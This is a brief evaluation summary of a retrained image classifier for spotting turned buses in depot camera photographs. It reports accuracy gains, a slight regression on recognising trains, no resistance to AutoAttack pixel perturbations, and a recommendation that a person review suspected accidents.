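| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Retraining largely fixed the classifier's errors on turned buses. Of the 400 photographs, the retrained classifier got 108 right that it had previously got wrong, and 14 wrong that it had previously got right. This raised accuracy by 23.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. The network's accuracy was about 13 points higher on the old scenes than under a new search.

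Overturned buses: no clear improvement. The intervals overlap, and the training poses did not include buses on their side or roof.

Retraining made the network slightly worse at recognizing trains in ordinary photographs. The network now gets 15 photographs right that it previously got wrong, but gets 35 wrong that it previously got right. Its accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. It labels 26 of those 35 trains "bus".

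Small pixel changes: no improvement. AutoAttack fools both networks on every photograph.

The depot should use the retrained network for its own cameras, but not for images that strangers upload. A person should review suspected accidents, and the next training set should include images of turned trains.
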